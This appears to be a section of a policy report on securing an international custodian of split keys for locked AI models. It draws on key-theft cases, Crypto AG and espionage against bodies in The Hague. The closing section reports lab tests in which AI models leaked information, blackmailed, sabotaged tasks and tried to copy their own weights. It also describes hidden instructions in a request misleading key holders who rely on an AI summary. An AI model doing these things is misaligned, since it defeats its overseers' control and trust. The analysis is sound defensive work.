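Moving a key holder's family addresses the most direct form of pressure. A custodian could pay for a partner, children and dependent parents to live near the holder and give them residence rights that don't depend on the job. It can't relocate every brother and cousin, and some relatives will refuse. If all seven families move to one city, that city's government gains the power over them that the home states lost, so the custodian would have to spread its holders over several countries. Relocation also does little about sanctions, which affected Prost in the Netherlands and Canada.

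A fixed term with no reappointment removes one source of pressure, since the holder has no reason to please the governments that would vote on a renewal. The OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years. A shorter term for key holders gives a recruiter less time but leaves more former holders to protect. The term should come with a pension that the custodian pays and no government can stop. Bustani's removal showed that the term should also be hard to cut short. Sanctions can outlast a term. Prost leaves the court in March 2027, and nothing in the order takes her off the list when she does.

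Choosing holders from states with opposed interests is the only one of these measures that still works after some holders have been compromised. If no government can reach more than two of the seven, a state that has coerced two still needs three more from among people its rivals watch and protect. In the earlier calculation, this limit cut the chance of disclosure from about 1% to 0.002%. Rival states can rely on this measure without trusting each other's nationals, as long as they believe that Chinese and American holders, for example, are unlikely to break the rules for the same client.

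The arrangement is weaker against denial, because two opposed governments may both want a model to stay locked. If each can reach two holders, together they have four, one more than they need to block a 5-of-7 key. The arrangement can also fail when the great powers reach an understanding, because holders from opposed blocs are independent only to the extent that the blocs disagree. A custodian could reserve a seat or two for holders from states that neither bloc can easily influence, but Japan's reaction to the sanctions on Akane suggests that such states are hard to find. Its foreign ministry called the measures "very unfortunate", according to KQ2, although she was a Japanese citizen and the president of the court.

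## Espionage against institutions that hold keys and secrets

Intruders have stolen keys from several companies that made or stored them for other people, without any employee agreeing to help. A custodian that chose honest key holders from opposed states and protected their families could still lose a model to attackers who don't need the holders' help.

| Theft | Way in | What the keys allowed | Time before discovery | Would requiring several people have helped? |
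|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | Emails to four employees | Calculating customers' login codes | Unpublished; short, according to RSA | Yes, if it applied to copying the key files |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Outdated web server | Impersonating websites | 32 days after entry | Only if people had approved each use |
| Gemalto, 2010–11 (reported) | Staff emails and files sent to customers | Decrypting mobile calls | About four years | No, because the keys left the company anyway |
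| Microsoft, 2023 | Unknown | Opening almost any Exchange Online mailbox | At least a month after first use | Possibly for moving the key, not for each login |

### Login codes and false certificates

RSA, an American security company, made SecurID tokens, small devices that show a new number every 30 seconds. The token calculates each number from a secret value called a seed. The user types the number along with a password, and a server with a copy of the seed checks the number. More than 25,000 organisations had about 40 million tokens in 2009, according to eWeek's *RSA Warns SecurID Customers of Data Breach*.

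The attackers who breached RSA emailed a spreadsheet about a "2011 Recruitment Plan" to employees who weren't obvious targets (Route Fifty, *RSA hack exploited Flash vulnerability*, 2011). Only four people received it, according to eWeek's *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details*. The email went to the junk folder, but one of the four opened it. Wanner (2011), in *RSA/EMC*, summarises how the spreadsheet used a previously unknown flaw in Adobe Flash to give the attackers control of the computer, after which they captured staff credentials. ITPro's *RSA hackers exploit Adobe flaw* reports that they sent the SecurID files to a machine at a hosting company. RSA stressed that it had detected the attack quickly, but the attackers had already taken the files.

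In its March announcement, which Sophos quotes, RSA said only that the stolen information might "reduce the effectiveness" of SecurID. In June, after an attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin, RSA acknowledged that the attackers there had used information from the theft, and offered customers new tokens. Its parent company put the cost at $66 million. If copying the seeds in bulk had required several people to insert smart cards, stolen passwords would not have been enough.

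The Dutch company DigiNotar issued the digital certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. It used smart cards and hardware security modules. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), which presents the security firm Fox-IT's first findings, reports that the certificate servers were in a physically secure room, but that anyone on the company's management network could reach them and one weak password gave access to them all.

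*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), Fox-IT's final report on the DigiNotar break-in, found that the intruder entered through a web server on 17 June 2011 and worked through the office network. The intruder reached the certificate servers on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July, using the signing keys without needing to copy them. Somebody at DigiNotar had to insert a smart card to activate a key, but several keys then stayed active so that the servers could sign routine lists of cancelled certificates. The module that held the keys also signed at least 531 false certificates for the intruder. Investigators could rule out misuse of only one group of keys, whose smart card had reportedly spent the whole period in a vault.

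Requiring five cards to activate a key would not have stopped DigiNotar's intruder from using any key that was already active. A custodian's key holders should therefore approve each use separately. The hardware security module should tie their approval to one model and one chip, and deactivate the key after each use.

DigiNotar found the false certificates on 19 July, after somebody repaired an automatic check that had stopped working. It revoked the ones it knew about and thought the problem was solved. But the intruder had deleted records, and the company kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled. The module's own logs were lost whenever it was switched off. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a browser warning about a false Google certificate that DigiNotar had missed. Somebody had been using it to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

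*Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not reporting the attack at once. It says the eavesdropping lasted almost two months, although large-scale use appears in Fox-IT's logs only from 4 August. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. A custodian would have similar reasons to keep quiet about a suspected theft. Its treaty should require it to tell all members immediately, so that they can search their data centres for the stolen model.

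### Keys in transit and keys left in use

Gemalto, a company based in Amsterdam, made about two billion SIM cards a year. Each card contains a secret key, and the mobile operator has a copy. Anyone else with a copy can record some calls over the air and decrypt them without asking the operator or leaving a trace.

In February 2015 The Intercept reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that American and British intelligence agencies had broken into Gemalto's network and collected keys in bulk. The agencies read the emails of employees of SIM makers and mobile operators, looking for files of keys sent between them. They reportedly collected about 85,000 keys from six email addresses in one two-week period.

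Gemalto announced six days later that it had reasonable grounds to believe the operation had happened. It said that the attackers had reached only its office networks, that by 2010 it was already sending most keys through a secure system, and that newer 3G and 4G networks resisted this kind of attack. It also said it had never supplied four of the twelve operators in the documents, so some of the keys must have come from other manufacturers. Gemalto had only six days to investigate two intelligence agencies, and the number of keys they took from it is still uncertain.

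The SIM business requires two organisations to have the same key, so somebody has to send it. A custodian can avoid this by creating each key inside the module that will use it. When it must move a key to a replacement module or a second site, the new module should first send its own public key, so that the old module can use it to encrypt the model's key before sending it.

The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major cyberattacks, describes how a group with links to China used a Microsoft key to break into email accounts. Microsoft still doesn't know how the group got the key. The group used it to forge the tokens that a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's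 software let it open government and business mailboxes too. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still changing keys of this type by hand, and it stopped changing them altogether after one change contributed to a major outage that year. Fear of losing access had made theft easier, as it did with the Minuteman codes if Blair's account is right. A custodian should rehearse key changes on a harmless model until they are routine.

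Microsoft investigated 46 explanations for the theft, including a corrupt insider and a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that a crashed computer had probably saved the key in a file, which the group could have reached through an engineer's account it had taken over in 2021. Microsoft then realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. The Board recommends keeping logs of access to a key while the key is in use and for at least two years afterwards, which means keeping them for at least 32 years if a model stays locked for 30.

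The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for an extra log and written its own alarm, called Big Yellow Taxi. Few of the other victims had bought the log. The earliest known break-in was on 15 May, but Microsoft's usual 30-day logs went back only to about that date, so the intrusion may have started earlier. Members of a custodian should therefore get the complete logs and write their own alarms rather than rely on the custodian's summary.

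After Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, it knew that anyone still using the key was an attacker, which helped it find the victims. A custodian could deliberately set a similar trap by keeping a few cards that appear to work but that nobody has a legitimate reason to use.

A company with more than a billion customers could not have several people approve each login. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that even traditional hardware modules may not suit some services of that size, though it wants their keys isolated. A custodian that unlocks a model a few times a month can use both hardware modules and approval by several people.

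The Board also reports that the security industry links the group to the RSA theft and to a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies. The 2009 attackers wanted to know how companies managed their login keys and which engineers had worked on the software. An intruder who can't reach a custodian's module could still use the custodian's office network to learn whom to bribe or threaten.

### The Swiss cipher company

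Crypto AG sold cipher machines from the Swiss canton of Zug to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two outlets relied on internal histories from both services, in which the CIA called the operation "the intelligence coup of the century". A Liechtenstein law firm hid the owners' identities using bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper certificates. The Germans sold their half in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

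The company sold secure machines to a few friendly governments and weakened ones to the rest. The weakened machines produced text that looked random but followed patterns that American codebreakers could exploit. The Americans and Germans read customers' messages even though the customers guarded their keys and machines properly. Iran's messages were readable during the 1979 hostage crisis, as were Argentina's during the Falklands war.

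Almost none of the staff knew who owned the company. In 1977 it dismissed an engineer who had fixed the weakness in machines in Syria. Hans Bühler, a salesman who also didn't know who owned the company, spent nine months in an Iranian prison from 1992 on suspicion of spying. His arrest led to press reports that the machines were rigged, but many governments continued to buy them. A custodian could vet every technician at a supplier and find nothing wrong, even if the supplier's owners had compromised its products.

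Customers could infer from Switzerland's neutrality how the Swiss state would behave in a war, but not who owned a company in Zug. Neutrality made the company more useful to its owners, because governments that would never have bought an American machine trusted a Swiss one. Swiss law didn't protect these customers either. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned the company and that some of its machines were weak.

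The Soviet Union and China never became customers. They suspected the company's Western ties and, unlike most of its customers, could make their own machines. If a custodian lets its members inspect its equipment, the inspectors should therefore include at least one state with the expertise and the motive to find a weakness.

A similar weakness in a custodian's encryption would let a government with the encrypted file work out the key without involving the key holders. As a precaution, several rival states could each enter a secret random number into the module, which would combine them by the method banks use for key parts. If even one number is random and stays secret, nobody can predict the resulting key. But a rigged module could ignore the numbers, so the custodian also has to check the module.

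### Spies in The Hague

International bodies are easier to approach than most banks or military bases. On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers in the car park of a hotel next to the headquarters of the chemical weapons body, the OPCW. The officers had equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks in the boot of their rented car, with an antenna pointing at the OPCW. The organisation was then working on the nerve-agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury.

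The men had entered on diplomatic passports, so the Dutch expelled them instead of prosecuting. One had kept a receipt for a taxi trip to a Moscow airport from a street beside a military intelligence base. They also had train tickets to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez tests samples for the OPCW. Russia called the visit routine. The United States charged the four men that October, along with three other Russian officers.

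The planned trip suggests that a custodian's contractors would need the same protection as its headquarters. The case also supports choosing a host country with a capable intelligence service. The Dutch, with British help, stopped the attack before it succeeded, and the OPCW has no counter-intelligence service of its own that could have followed the four men from the airport.

The International Criminal Court, whose officials were already under pressure from several governments, noticed unusual activity on its network in September 2023 and took systems offline, which disrupted its work for weeks. The following month it said the attack was espionage. In June 2025, in the same week as a NATO summit in The Hague, it detected another sophisticated attack, which it said it had contained. The court did not name an attacker or say what the intruders had taken when it announced either attack.

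A court has to exchange documents with lawyers, witnesses and police forces in many countries, so it can't disconnect its main systems for long. A custodian's office would have the same problem, but its key modules would not, provided their network never connects to the office network.

### Offline modules, rival suppliers and open designs

The thefts, Crypto AG and the attacks in The Hague suggest different precautions, none of which works against everything.

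| Defence | Works best against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|
| Offline module | Intruders on the office network, as at DigiNotar | A rigged module or weak encryption |
| Equipment from rival suppliers | Secret ownership of one supplier | A flaw that both designs share |
| Open design | Weaknesses in the published plans | A device that differs from the plans |
| Inspection by opposed states | Rigged equipment | Break-ins after the inspection |
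| Several sites | Seizure by one host | Software that every site uses |

A custodian can work offline more easily than most organisations, because only the request and a short encrypted key have to pass through the module, not the encrypted weights. Staff can carry the request and key in and out as printed codes for a scanner to read, as long as the module rejects anything that isn't in the expected format. USB sticks are riskier. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached offline computers that way.

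To guard against a dishonest supplier, a custodian could encrypt each model twice, for example with one key in an American module and the other in a Chinese one. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of being under hostile control, independently of the other, and that hostile control is enough to steal or block a key. With one supplier, the risks of theft and blocked access are both 5%. With two suppliers whose keys are both necessary, the risk of theft falls to 0.25%, but the risk of blocked access rises to 9.75%. If any two of three suppliers' modules are enough, both risks are about 0.7%. This requires a third supplier that neither bloc controls, which is hard to confirm, as the Crypto AG case showed.

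The approved AI chip is still a common weak point, because a backdoor there would defeat every module.

Aarne and Petrie think commercial security chips may be too weak for this kind of work, because manufacturers rush them to market and buyers can't judge their quality. They prefer open designs that experts from many countries can study, and cite projects such as OpenTitan. Rival states would have to justify each design choice to one another, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. This approach suits software and a chip's logical design better than tamper-proof casings, because mathematical checks work poorly on physical protection. For casings, they suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside another's. Duplicating the protection might raise its cost from 5% of the price of an AI chip to 10%, which a custodian could easily afford for a few modules.

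An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. A custodian could buy 20 identical modules, let inspectors from opposed states choose ten at random to take apart, and use the others. If the supplier had rigged one module, the inspectors would have a 50% chance of opening it. If it had rigged four, they would have a 96% chance of opening at least one. They would also have to recognise the tampering, so their skill matters as much as the number of modules. The inspectors should never touch the modules that go into service, because they could rig those themselves.

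### More than one host

A government that hosts a custodian can cut off its electricity, refuse visas to its staff or send soldiers into the building. It can also tap the lines outside and pressure local contractors. Treaties usually promise that an international body's premises are inviolable, but the custodian would have no army to enforce that promise. A second building doesn't help if it is in the same country as the first, as is the case for the two buildings that hold the internet's root key.

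Sites should hold shares of a key rather than full copies, for the same reason that people should. Suppose each site has a 2% chance a year of a successful secret break-in. If each of three sites holds a complete key, an attacker has a 5.9% chance a year of getting it. If each site holds only one share and any two shares are enough, the chance falls to 0.12%, and the custodian can still lose one site without losing the key. These figures assume that break-ins are independent. If all three sites install the same faulty update on the same day, one flaw could expose them all, and splitting the key would give much less protection.

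The custodian should also store the encrypted models outside the countries that host key shares. Otherwise, a host that seized them would need one fewer share from abroad. The custodian should choose hosts that distrust one another and would object publicly if one of them interfered, which is safer than relying on a country's reputation for neutrality.

A host country that protects a custodian from foreign spies will also learn a lot about the custodian's staff. But Dutch intelligence could protect the OPCW without seeing its confidential files. A custodian should seek a similar arrangement, with the host watching the streets and airports and the custodian's own mixed team guarding the rooms that contain modules.

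### AI systems with staff access

A custodian would probably want AI systems to search its logs, check its software and summarise requests. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system with this kind of access meets the usual definition of an insider, because its access is authorised and it can do harm, deliberately or not. Many American insider-threat rules refer only to people, so they don't cover AI systems.

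In laboratory tests, AI models have leaked information, resorted to blackmail, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models don't necessarily behave this way in normal use. They recommend testing each system in the conditions where it will be used, monitoring it continuously and limiting the damage it can do if both precautions fail.

They also call the risk from AI systems "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff, which overstates the similarity. An AI system has no children to threaten, and a custodian can test it thousands of times and restore an earlier version, which it can't do with a person. But copies of one model are far less independent than seven people. If all seven key holders rely on the same model to summarise a request, an attacker who hides misleading instructions in the request may deceive them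 all at once. Key holders should therefore read the original request themselves, and no AI system should have a credential that counts towards the threshold.
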